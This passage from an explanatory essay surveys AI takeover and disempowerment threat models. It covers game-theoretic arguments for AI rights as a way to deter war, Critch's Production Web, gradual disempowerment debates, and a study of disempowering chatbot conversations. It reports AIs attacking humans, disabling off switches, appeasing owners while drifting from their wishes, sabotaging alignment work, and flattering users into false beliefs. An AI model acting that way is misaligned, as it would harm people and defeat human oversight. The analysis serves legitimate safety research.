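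Threatening punishment would not deter an AI that already expects to be deleted, because it has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted might help. Humans could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it better. If this shifted 1,500 of the payoff from humans to the AI, humans who exploited an obedient AI would get 3,500 and the AI would get 1,500. The AI would prefer this outcome to war, which would give it 1,000, and humans would prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which would give them 3,000.

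Any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 would work in this example, but the result is fragile. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the AI would still need more than 1,000 to obey, while humans would give up at most 999. Humans would also be tempted to take the right back later, because whatever the AI gains from it comes at their expense.

### Making trade worth more than war

Trade can leave both sides better off. In Salib and Goldstein's example, a buyer and a seller each get a payoff of 3 if they exchange goods for money and 1 if they don't. Without a contract, each would do best by taking what the other offers and giving nothing in return, so they don't trade. A contract removes this temptation if a court will make whoever breaks it pay damages.

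An AI might, for example, design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. It would need property rights so that its owner could not confiscate the computing time, and the right to sue for harm so that people could not extort better terms by threatening to destroy it.

Salib and Goldstein rely on many small contracts to keep the peace, with a total value that exceeds the gains from war. A contract not to attack would be useless, since a successful attacker would leave nobody able to enforce it. If each trade gives each side 3 and a surprise attack gives the attacker 5,000 once, trade is worth more than attacking after 1,667 rounds (3 × 1,667 = 5,001). This ignores discounting (valuing the future less than the present), which they say would generally just increase the number of rounds required.

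That is true only for very patient players. If each round is worth a fraction d of the one before, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. A player that values each round 0.1 per cent less than the last gets at most 3,000 from trade, so it does better by attacking, however long trade could last. A 0.1 per cent chance per round that the peace will collapse has the same effect. Frequent trade makes the condition much easier to meet. With one trade a day, a player can discount the future by up to about 20 per cent a year and still prefer trade.

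Salib and Goldstein also set an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, however much it has already earned. A real attacker could keep its past earnings, so it would compare the value of an attack only with the trade still to come. A long history of trade would therefore not be enough to keep the peace, because each side must also expect profitable trade to continue. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their result requires a game with no fixed last round.

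If trade is worth more than war, the game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual attack is still an equilibrium. Let V be the value of continued trade to each side and q the probability that the other side will keep the peace. Trading is better if qV > 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), which means q > 1,000/(V − 4,000). The two sides therefore need less trust in each other as trade becomes more valuable. If V is 6,000, q must be above 50 per cent, but if V is 24,000, it only needs to be above 5 per cent.

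Salib and Goldstein think the law could also create some of this trust. If humans granted AIs rights while still able to exploit them, they would give up something valuable, which would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

Human conflicts provide some evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between them today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review that Salib and Goldstein cite found that about twice as many studies link trade with peace as find the opposite. But none of these groups was likely to outgrow the others the way AIs might outgrow humans.

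### Whether humans would have anything to sell

Humans could start by selling AIs computers, land and energy, but they can sell each of these only once. In the long run they would have to sell their labour, which Salib and Goldstein argue could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her own tax return in half an hour, losing $500 of work. She instead hires an accountant who needs a full hour but charges $300. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning that the work she gives up to do the return is worth less than the work the lawyer would give up.

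An AI might hire people to maintain its servers, depending on whether it was short of chip time or energy. Suppose doing the job itself would use chip time worth 100 to the AI, while the food and energy that support a human worker are worth 10. The AI gains by hiring the human. But if energy were so scarce that the worker's share was worth 150, the AI would rather do the job itself and use the energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI this short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

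Some people hope that capable AIs would end energy shortages, perhaps with fusion power, and would then be short mainly of specialised chips, which humans don't need to survive. This is not very reassuring, because making and running chips takes energy, land and minerals that people also use. Comparative advantage also shows only that an AI would gain more from trading with people than from leaving them alone. It could gain even more by taking their resources, so the case for peace still depends on the AI having much to lose from war.

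### Copies, wealth and weapons

Copying could reduce what AIs earn from trade. If many copies of a skilled AI compete for the same work, the price of that work should fall towards the cost of the chips and electricity the copies use. If this cut an AI's gain from 3 to 0.3 per trade, the AI would need 16,667 rounds of trade to gain as much as it would from an attack worth 5,000.

Salib and Goldstein note that hardware supply limits how many copies can run, and they would not give AIs a right to reproduce without oversight. But their model treats all AIs as a single player, partly because identical copies with the same goal might act as one, so it leaves out competition between AIs. Copies that acted as one could keep their prices high but could also attack together. AXRP's *44* (2025), an interview with Salib, raises the question of whether companies could profit from making AIs with rights.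 A company that could not keep its AI's earnings would have less reason to pay for its training.

AIs that grew rich could buy weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that rights make a difference only for AIs of moderate power, since weaker ones pose little threat and much stronger ones don't need to trade. In their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights would at worst delay a war. They concede that the delay could turn a war humans might have won into one they would certainly lose.

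Whether giving AIs rights to delay a war is worth the risk depends on humans' odds of winning an early war and the chance of a later one. Suppose that refusing rights would certainly lead to an early war, which humans would win half the time, and that humans would always lose a later war. If there is a 30 per cent chance that AIs with rights will eventually attack, humans keep control 70 per cent of the time with rights and 50 per cent without them. But if humans would win an early war 90 per cent of the time, rights improve their chances only if the risk of a later attack is below 10 per cent. This comparison understates the case for rights by leaving out the damage of an early war and the gains from trade, but overstates it by assuming that war is certain without rights.

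Salib and Goldstein would give AIs duties as well as rights, to stop them from growing too powerful. The law could forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence, or from improving themselves without human oversight. It could also require them to record how they use computing power. Courts could enforce these rules with fines, because AIs would have property to lose. Salib and Goldstein would not give AIs broad privacy rights, because secrecy would make it harder to judge how powerful they are.

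Humans could also ensure that war would still harm AIs. Even an unreliable off switch would help, as would a system that crippled advanced chip production after an AI takeover. But Goldstein's own analysis of war lists off switches and limits on self-improvement among the issues on which compromise would be especially hard. AIs would also have a reason to disable such a system before attacking.

### Who would enforce the rights

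An AI would have to trust human courts and police, at least at first. Salib and Goldstein reply that many countries enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who cannot vote. Governments rarely tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of trading with them. The comparison is imperfect, since foreign companies have human owners and often a home government that can retaliate.

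International-relations realists believe that law has little effect on states because no higher authority can enforce it, and someone might say the same of law between humans and AIs. Salib and Goldstein answer that law guides individual judges, police officers and company managers. Without a change in the law, these people would go on treating AIs as property even if cooperation would be better for everyone. Their answer is persuasive as long as neither side can overpower the courts, but they admit that neither side can credibly promise not to capture or destroy the courts.

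Salib and Goldstein would rather grant AIs rights too early than too late, and suggest granting them once AIs can reliably use them for their own benefit. Some current systems would make poor negotiators. Salib and Goldstein cite a report of a customer who talked a chatbot into an 80 per cent discount on an £8,000 order. They compare such systems to children, who can legally back out of contracts in most American states.

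Humans might find it hard to take back rights that they grant to AIs early. Salib and Goldstein, however, think people would quickly unite against AIs that had done something frightening, such as attempting a takeover, and that the rights would not stand in the way. But the more easily humans can withdraw the rights, the less reason AIs have to rely on them. An AI might fear losing its rights because of something another AI did.

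## Automated economies that gradually stop serving people

Trade might keep the peace between humans and AIs as long as each side has something the other wants to buy. But people could lose control of civilisation without a war. If companies run by AI came to prefer trading with one another, humans might matter less and less to the economy, without any AI planning this or trying to seize power.

### The Production Web

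In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how an automated economy could gradually stop serving people. His story, the Production Web, begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Competing companies turn it into management software that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct staff and settle quarrels without them. It spreads through nearly every industry and sometimes replaces the chief executive, because firms that keep people in charge fall behind.

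The most automated firms negotiate faster and close more deals, so a small economy forms among them. It includes firms in materials, property, construction and utilities, as well as new manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything. Together they can operate without outside input. One of them develops software that does engineering work, including upgrades to the management software. Within a few years, software and robots have replaced all the workers at most of these firms, and the workers leave with generous retirement packages.

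At first people do very well, because goods are cheap and plentiful. But the automated firms switch to digital currencies because human-run banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they would need for an audit. Board members can no longer tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Lawsuits fail because antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting low prices.

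Loosely speaking, each firm aims to maximise production in its industry, but its actual objectives are encoded in a huge, opaque set of parameters that developers tuned for good business results in the software's early days. By the time people agree that these objectives threaten them, the firms' facilities are well defended and supply so many basic needs that nobody can shut them down. The firms no longer have to please anyone, and they gradually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air, until humans can't survive.

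Critch tells the story four times, with different events along the way and the same ending.

| Version | What AI takes over first | How banks and governments respond |
|---|---|---|
| Management first | Managers' jobs | Firms bypass the banks, and regulators lose track of them |
| Engineering first | Programmers' jobs, then managers' | As in the first version |
| Banks adapt | Managers' jobs | Banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms |
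| Fast version | Deal-making between companies | Governments hesitate because everybody seems to benefit |

In the third version, some people ask their governments to shut the firms down, but doing so would mean civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them. In the fast version, automated organisations cover the Earth with factories that build more factories in little more than a year. Three of these organisations avoid a war by dividing the planet between them, but their successful cooperation does not help humans.

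### Processes that don't depend on who carries them out

Critch uses these stories to introduce the "robust agent-agnostic process", his term for a social process that unfolds in much the same way no matter which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one walker gets distracted, the group keeps going and the walker hurries to catch up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times without changing the destination. Someone who wanted to keep one walker away from the restaurant might find it easier to change the whole group's mind than that walker's.

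In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more. Critch describes this pressure as a control loop, which corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat turns on the heating when a room gets cold. If one firm keeps its human managers, it loses customers and investors to faster firms, and the economy as a whole continues to automate.

Suppose ten firms of equal size compete. Nine are fully automated and grow by 15 per cent a year, while the tenth keeps people in charge and grows by 5 per cent. After 20 years, the tenth firm's share of the market falls from 10 per cent to less than 2. Persuading a second firm to keep its managers would only make that firm lose market share too. A rule that bound all ten would stop the decline, provided no firm could escape it by moving abroad, as firms do in Critch's third version.

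Critch recommends working on both the agents and the process. Developers could give every AI system a strong preference against pushing humans aside, and governments and companies could reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He also thinks some agent-agnostic processes are good. For example, he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at regulating AI, which might help regulation keep up with the technology.

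Races between AI developers are another example, which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed in 2016. If every company with strict safety standards falls behind, the leaders will have lax standards, whichever companies they are. But Critch notes that later policy research also found precedents for races to the top and to the middle, and that competition probably works differently in different industries. For instance, competition could raise standards where customers avoid unsafe products.

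Critch wrote all four endings, so their agreement illustrates his concept but is no evidence that the real economy is heading the same way. The stories also leave a gap that the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander had noticed earlier. *Ascended Economy?* (2016), published on his blog Slate Star Codex, imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants to help humanity, the workers want to support their families, the chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys the car to take her child to soccer practice. Algorithms and robots then replace the inventor, the workers and the chief executive. Eventually an automated fund owns the company, and its batteries power trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy keeps growing but no longer serves anybody's purposes.

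Alexander doubted this would happen. The first companies must sell to people, and the next ones to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with a human customer. Every chain of ownership should also end with a human investor. A loop of companies trading only with each other would have to form by accident, for instance if a steel company accepted mining robots as payment and a robot company accepted steel. Purposes might also drift along a very long chain. If each company met 99 per cent of the next one's real needs, only 37 per cent would still be met after 100 links. Alexander expected superintelligence to arrive before such an economy could develop.

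### Where an aligned firm would go wrong

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point in the discussion that followed Critch's post. He asked at what point a firm would act against its shareholders if its AI was aligned with them. Such a firm would automate fully, trade with other automated firms and invest nearly everything it earned. But the proceeds would still belong to the shareholders, who could spend them as they liked. An aligned chief executive would tell the board if the company was heading for catastrophe. If food or oxygen ran short, aligned AIs would work as hard to secure them as they had to build factories. Christiano concluded that the firms in the story must be misaligned in the ordinary sense.

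Critch replied that the boards would give up control themselves. At first, the automated chief executive consults the board regularly. This slows the company down, so the board tells it to consult less. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board accepts this to keep up with competitors. The boards are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, since every board would prefer all companies to slow down together but none can arrange it alone.

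Christiano answered that if a system keeps its owners content from day to day while drifting away from what they really want, it is a textbook case of misalignment. An aligned system would return the shareholders' resources when they asked, however fast it had been working.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "alignment". Critch treats it as a matter of degree and thinks it is dangerous to regard nearly complete alignment as complete. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99 per cent of what people care about, and the losses compounded, practically nothing would remain. But the losses would compound only if nobody corrected them along the way, and the AI's consultations with the board were supposed to correct them.

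The rest of the disagreement is about how much a firm or investor gives up by continuing to serve human purposes. Christiano thinks it is very little. Suppose the average investor reinvests 99 per cent of income, while another reinvests 95 per cent and spends the rest on people. If growth is proportional to the share reinvested, the second investor's slice of the world economy falls by about 30 per cent while the economy grows 10,000-fold. (Christiano's own rough figure was a half.) The decline is slow, and the investor still ends up thousands of times richer. In the example of the ten firms, by contrast, keeping people in charge lowered the careful firm's growth by ten percentage points a year, and the firm almost vanished. Critch agrees that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but expects firms that ignore human values to have a real advantage early on, while AI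 is transforming the economy.

Shulman argued that governments would intervene. In 2021 the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year and China more than $14 trillion, out of a world total of more than $130 trillion. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else. Leaders with even roughly honest AI advisers would know that they would die along with everybody else if they did nothing. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He also accepted that the situation could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the great powers.

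Critch estimated a chance of at least 10 per cent that humanity would die out this century after two or more cultures gradually gave up control of their technology. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent. By 2024 he had raised his estimate for extinction after a gradual handover to 50 per cent, with most of the risk between 2030 and 2040. These figures are personal judgements and don't come from a model.

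Critch is right only if caution is expensive and companies or governments fail for years to reach an agreement, even as the danger becomes obvious. Christiano and Shulman's view depends on AI systems being aligned well enough to report bad news unprompted and hand back control, and on leaders acting on what they hear. The Production Web seems unlikely if AIs are that well aligned, but much more plausible if they are aligned only well enough to keep customers satisfied.

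### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to economies, cultures and states. It gives two reasons why these institutions often produce roughly what people want. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't function without human work, thought and cooperation. If AI could supply all three, institutions would have less need to keep people healthy, educated and content.

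People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Wages have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of it. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI might also take over the more complex work, and most people would then lose both their income and their influence over what the economy produces.

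Companies would have strong reasons to replace workers with AI. They can copy a skilled AI for the price of computing power, whereas a skilled worker takes years to train. Employers must also follow rules on wages and safety and pay social security contributions for workers, but few such rules apply to AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, fewer of them train for it, which gives employers another reason to automate. Kulveit and colleagues present one simplified projection in which wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising pay would be poor evidence that workers were safe.

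States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. This gives rulers a reason to educate citizens and grant them rights, and lets police officers and soldiers refuse an order. Some oil-rich states depend less on their citizens because they can live on oil revenue without taxing them much, so they have less reason to listen to them. A government that ran on taxes from AI companies, with an automated police force and army, could be in a similar position. It might also be able to predict protests and stop them before they grew.

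Culture depends on people too. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to die out with them. If AIs could create ideas and pass them to one another, this limit would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of Sydney, an emotionally volatile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Articles about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of text could bring out the same character in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could reproduce it easily.

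Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with excellent public services and entertainment, but control a shrinking part of what happens. Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to get land, energy or food because AIs outbid them. Relative disempowerment could go on for a long time without much complaint, but Kulveit and colleagues still consider it an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources towards its own ends.

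### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to repair another only shifts the burden to the second. For example, if workers lost their wages and the state taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income, people would then depend on the goodwill of a state that no longer depended on them.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers earn 60 and owners of capital 40. AI then raises output to 1,000, all of which goes to the owners. A 10 per cent tax would raise 100 units, as much as the whole economy used to produce and enough to support people easily. But a strike, which could once have stopped most of the economy, would now stop nothing. Workers would have to rely on their votes to keep the tax in place, when the government no longer needed their labour or their income tax.

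A state could regulate AI-made media to protect people from manipulation, but this would give it more control over what citizens think. More direct democracy could keep the state in check, but would leave the state more exposed to a culture that AI had distorted. Companies could spend their growing wealth on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies, governments and individuals would each adopt AI for its usefulness, and those that refused would tend to lose ground. In this respect gradual disempowerment is an agent-agnostic process like Critch's, but it involves more of society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest limits on what AIs may own or decide, taxes on AI revenue, faster democratic procedures and AI delegates that represent people's interests. But the more value people give up by obeying a limit,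 the greater their incentive to evade it, and countries that adopt such limits may lose influence to those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

The argument is strongest in explaining why past progress is a poor guide. Technology has mostly made people better off, but always in societies that needed them. The argument is weaker on how strong each incentive would be. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how much a country would lose by keeping people in charge, and their conclusion depends on the size of that loss as much as Critch's does.

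### Whether this is a separate danger

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that the convincing versions of this threat reduce to one of two others, either misaligned AI or a small group of people ending up with most of the power. He thinks it is about ten times less likely that all humans will lose power even though researchers have solved alignment.

Davidson first argues that people as a whole would still be rich, even though ownership might become extremely concentrated. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital. If AIs earn wages, competition between copies may leave them nothing to save, and governments could tax their income at more than 50 per cent. People's spending would therefore shape production and culture. Davidson also argues that people whom AI had manipulated would visibly do badly, and that others would imitate those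 who were flourishing.

He makes a similar argument about the state. Citizens might lose influence, but he doesn't see how the presidents and chief executives at the top would lose theirs. There are only a few dozen of them, and truthful AI advisers could warn them what was coming and help them reach a deal.

Kulveit answered in the comments that the threat remains even if each AI does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wishes reasonably well. Property and taxes depend on a state that enforces them, so Davidson's argument relies even more on the state. A co-author added that workers who lose their savings can still earn a living, whereas pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. People who lived entirely on investments would be in the pensioners' position.

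Kulveit also thinks that consumers have less control over culture than Davidson supposes, because culture shapes what consumers want. He points to anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, who have almost no economic power but influence political debate among far richer Americans. Davidson replied that humans would still own the AIs that produced culture. Kulveit answered that many owners would use those AIs to make money by whatever means worked, as they use clickbait now.

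Kulveit argues that the head of a large institution is often more its servant than its master. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king lost control of the money long ago. A government's AIs might likewise serve the institution, and its human leaders would merely approve the AIs' decisions. If the AIs served the president personally, the republic would become a dictatorship, which citizens and officials would resist.

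Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and James II was overthrown. To this commenter, the history looks more like an AI takeover by force, after which other countries surrender peacefully. Kulveit's example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but it is weak evidence that people would lose real power peacefully.

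The two sides also disagree about how competition would affect good intentions. A co-author described a bargain in which a leader stays rich and powerful for a hundred years and then lets an AI take over. If some leaders accept, others may have to do the same to survive. The co-author's main worry, however, was that safe AI would perform much worse than unsafe AI, so companies would choose not to align their systems even though they knew how. Davidson would count that as misalignment, so this disagreement, too, is partly about what the word means.

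Davidson tried to build the best case against his own position. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs of countries. Their AIs don't seek power, but they use more than 99 per cent of the resources they control for purposes of no value to humans. People could insist on truthful AI, but many prefer systems that flatter them and their political allies. These people adopt ideologies that justify handing over control, and those who object are a shrinking minority. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought millions of AI researchers would probably solve the remaining alignment problems in the meantime, unless the AIs were sabotaging the work.

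He also questioned whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. He argued that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI might give them more effective control over their future by deciding on their behalf. He prefers to judge decisions by whether they are good for people, whoever makes them. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that the decisions would stay good once people had no power to change them.

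Davidson's argument depends on AI advisers telling unwelcome truths, leaders wanting to hear them, and governments continuing to protect property and share income after they have stopped needing most of their citizens. His critics are right only if competition or cultural change can defeat the combined efforts of wealthy owners, officials and honest AIs. Even if Davidson is right, most people might still lose their influence to a small elite. That would be a different catastrophe from the one Kulveit and colleagues describe, but it would come about in much the same way.

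### Resistance and the chance to reverse course

Davidson suggests that people could deal with gradual disempowerment when it appears, since they would have years to study it and powerful AI to help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) helps to judge this suggestion by treating disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. A society that relies on AI for nearly everything may still be able to change course. In the Production Web, society loses this ability once the firms' facilities are well defended and meet people's basic needs, which happens before most people see the danger.

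Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises all gradual scenarios for including only feedback that makes matters worse. Societies in these scenarios slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real societies argue, organise and fight back. People decide whether to use what technology makes possible, and their decisions depend on how they interpret AI as well as on what it does, just as depositors who believe a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a healthy bank.

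The criticism is fair, since Kulveit and colleagues say much more about why resistance might fail than about how it might succeed. Resistance makes a smooth decline less likely, but it could lead to violent upheaval as easily as to sensible reform. Jedlička expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI alone could provoke major social conflict, and calls such a break in social life a "social singularity".

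### Evidence on reliance

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI assistants affect people's control over their own lives, and two of its authors also co-wrote the original argument. It analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Under its definition, people are disempowered in a situation to the extent that they believe false things about it, make value judgements that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Merely losing a skill doesn't count, so a driver who relies on satellite navigation is not disempowered.

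To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations instead of the researchers. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical work, and a larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe". In a comparison with human ratings, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level. The filter kept almost 90 per cent of the relevant conversations.

The ratings mostly measure the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or did next. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, found in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. It usually arose because the chatbot agreed too readily with what the user already believed, including claims of persecution by intelligence agencies. Severe cases in which users handed over their moral judgements or personal decisions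 were rarer, but each kind occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations.

| Topic | Conversations with moderate or severe potential |
|---|---|
| Relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Society and culture | About 5% |
| Healthcare and wellness | About 5% |
| Software development | Below 1% |

Software development made up about 40 per cent of all conversations, which kept the overall rate low. But at 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 per cent would mean 76,000 severe cases of potential reality distortion.

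Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm within the same conversation. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018 per cent. Some users, for example, sent a partner messages that the chatbot had written and immediately regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". These rates probably understate the problem, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

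A second analysis covered more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. The increase might reflect new models, greater willingness to confide in a chatbot or a change in who leaves ratings, but Sharma and colleagues could not separate these causes.

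The ratings bear on Davidson's claim that people will turn away from AI that harms them. Users gave above-average approval to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they had already adopted false beliefs, presumably because they hadn't noticed the beliefs were false. Approval was well below average only when there were signs that users had made value judgements or taken actions at odds with their own values, which they often said they regretted. Consumers may therefore turn away from AI only when they recognise the harm, and may even favour AI that harms them without their noticing. Training models on such ratings could make these unnoticed harms worse. But in a test of one of Anthropic's own preference models, which score answers during training, choosing the highest-scoring answers neither reduced disempowering answers nor increased them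 by much.

This evidence is about individuals using one company's product, and it doesn't show that humanity is losing influence over its institutions. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible link between the two. Before AIs compete with people directly, teams of people and AIs will probably outcompete people who work alone. If the people in those teams let the AI make judgements that don't reflect their values, important work could drift away from human values while humans still seemed to be in charge.

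Reliance could also increase the influence of a model that never changes. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) makes a theoretical argument that a system that can only give advice gains power as its user stops checking that advice. If the user at first follows a tenth of its suggestions without checking them, and a year later follows nine tenths without checking, the system's unchecked influence has grown ninefold, but a safety test of any single answer would give the same result as before.

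To test the larger argument, researchers would need to measure institutions as well as conversations. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AIs make, the share of popular media that people create, and how much elections still affect what governments do.

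## Whether competition wears away good values over the long run

Gradual disempowerment could happen within decades, but competition might wear away good values more slowly, over millions of years. Leisure, mercy, art and perhaps even conscious experience use resources that a rival could put into growth. If competition never ends, those who give them up may outcompete those who keep them, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants.

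### Labour, alignment and the values themselves

The worry that competition wears away good values combines three questions: whether human workers can compete with machines, whether developers can get AI to pursue good goals, and whether having good goals is itself a competitive disadvantage.

Human values could do well in the long run even though human workers probably can't compete. If technology keeps improving, machines should eventually do almost every job better and more cheaply than people can. But people don't have to do the work themselves to have it serve their purposes. The trustees of a museum can decide to have a painting restored and hire someone to do it, even if none of them can paint. AI systems could likewise earn money, negotiate and provide defence for people who do none of this themselves. This works only if people keep control of the proceeds, and firms and states that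 no longer need people might not let them.

Getting AI to pursue good goals may cost extra, and researchers call this extra cost an alignment tax. For example, it is easier to count clicks than to measure whether readers are better informed, so a company that only wants clicks may get a more effective system for the same money. Better alignment methods could reduce this cost, perhaps to zero.

Good values could themselves be a handicap in competition. An AI that perfectly serves an honest person won't lie to win a contract, but one that perfectly serves a dishonest person will. Better alignment wouldn't remove this difference, because both systems already do what their owners want.

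### Races that nobody wants

Suppose two civilisations are racing to settle 100 empty galaxies. At full speed, they burn 60 galaxies as fuel and end up with 20 each. At a slower pace, they burn 10 and end up with 45 each. If both want galaxies to live in, the race is negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available alternative. To slow down, they need a way to trust each other, but neither has to give up anything it cares about.

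Suppose one of two competitors cares only about expanding as fast as possible, regardless of what is left afterwards. Coordination can fix negative-sum competition, but it can't fix this conflict, because that competitor prefers the destructive outcome and has no reason to slow down. The other can match its speed, stop it by force or accept a smaller share.

*Burning the Cosmic Commons*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), models a race to colonise the stars. Spacecraft called seeds land at stars, grow colonies and launch more seeds towards more distant stars. Nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, so each star goes to whoever arrives first. Colonists have varied or changeable values, and each colony chooses its own strategy. Eventually, the frontier belongs to the descendants of those who expanded fastest, whatever most of the original colonists wanted.

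How fast colonists spread depends on their average speed over a whole generation, including the time a colony spends building new seeds. Suppose seeds travel 100 light years at half the speed of light, which takes 200 years, and colonies grow for 100 years before launching. The frontier then advances 100 light years every 300 years. If ten of a colony's seeds usually succeed, it might instead launch after only 50 years, have two succeed, and advance 100 light years every 250 years. After 3,000 years, the colonists who launch early are 1,200 light years out and the others only 1,000. The pressure to launch earlier stops when each colony produces just one successful seed on average, because any lineage that launched even sooner would die out.

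Most of what a frontier colony builds is lost on the way. In Hanson's example, a colony values a trillion plain seeds as highly as a million that can penetrate twice as far, or a thousand that can penetrate four times as far. The numbers fall so steeply because dust and radiation destroy seeds at every stage of the journey. If a plain seed has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving, halving the risk per light year raises the chance to one in a million.

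The model predicts that large amounts of resources stay unused, because few colonists remain far behind the frontier and those who do are hurrying to catch up. The universe is therefore less completely burnt out than the title suggests.

If the colonists all preferred a slower expansion, they could agree on one. They would probably have to agree before they scattered, because ships travelling at a large fraction of the speed of light would be very hard to police. Hanson (2008) later argued that the mix of personalities among our descendants, from those who strip their surroundings as fast as possible to those who disturb them little, depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

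Selection also needs many generations to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's settlers travel short distances, whereas settlers who aimed straight for remote galaxies would go through few generations and use limited resources. A wave of settlement that moves in hops of 100 light years takes ten million generations to cross a billion light years, while a probe that flew directly would take one. Competition among settlers who flew directly would therefore have far less opportunity to change what they wanted.

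### Copying a rival's strategy

Competition need not wear away good values if those who hold them can do whatever their rivals do. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, imagines that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each should end up with as much influence as the AI, and humans should keep 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor.

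The argument relies on the strategy-stealing assumption that whatever an unaligned AI does to gain influence, a group of humans with similar resources can do something equivalent and gain about as much. "Stealing" here means copying. If the unaligned AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can make the same trades and give its owners the profits. People don't yet know what they want in the long run, so the influence they gain also has to be flexible enough for them to decide later how to use it.

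A majority can copy a minority's strategy more easily than a minority can copy a majority's. For example, an AI might do business only with partners who share its goals. Humans can do the same if their own goals are at least as common as the AI's, but a small minority would find few partners.

The argument is about keeping a share of influence, not about how large that share is at the start. One commenter on the essay wondered how humans who had solved alignment would come to face unaligned AI that held only 1 per cent of the resources. If unaligned AI had taken 60 per cent before anyone could align it, perfect copying from then on would leave humans with 40 per cent.

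Another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that an AI could both defer to its user and compete with unaligned AI, because a deferential AI would go along with its user's mistakes. Users might also be unable to understand the subtle strategies that their AI would need to copy. Christiano replied that users want, among other things, to gain resources and stay in control of them, and that an AI could pursue this even if they couldn't tell which resources would prove useful. This would work only if the AI understood its users well enough to know what they would want on reflection, which is a large part of the alignment problem.

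### Where copying fails

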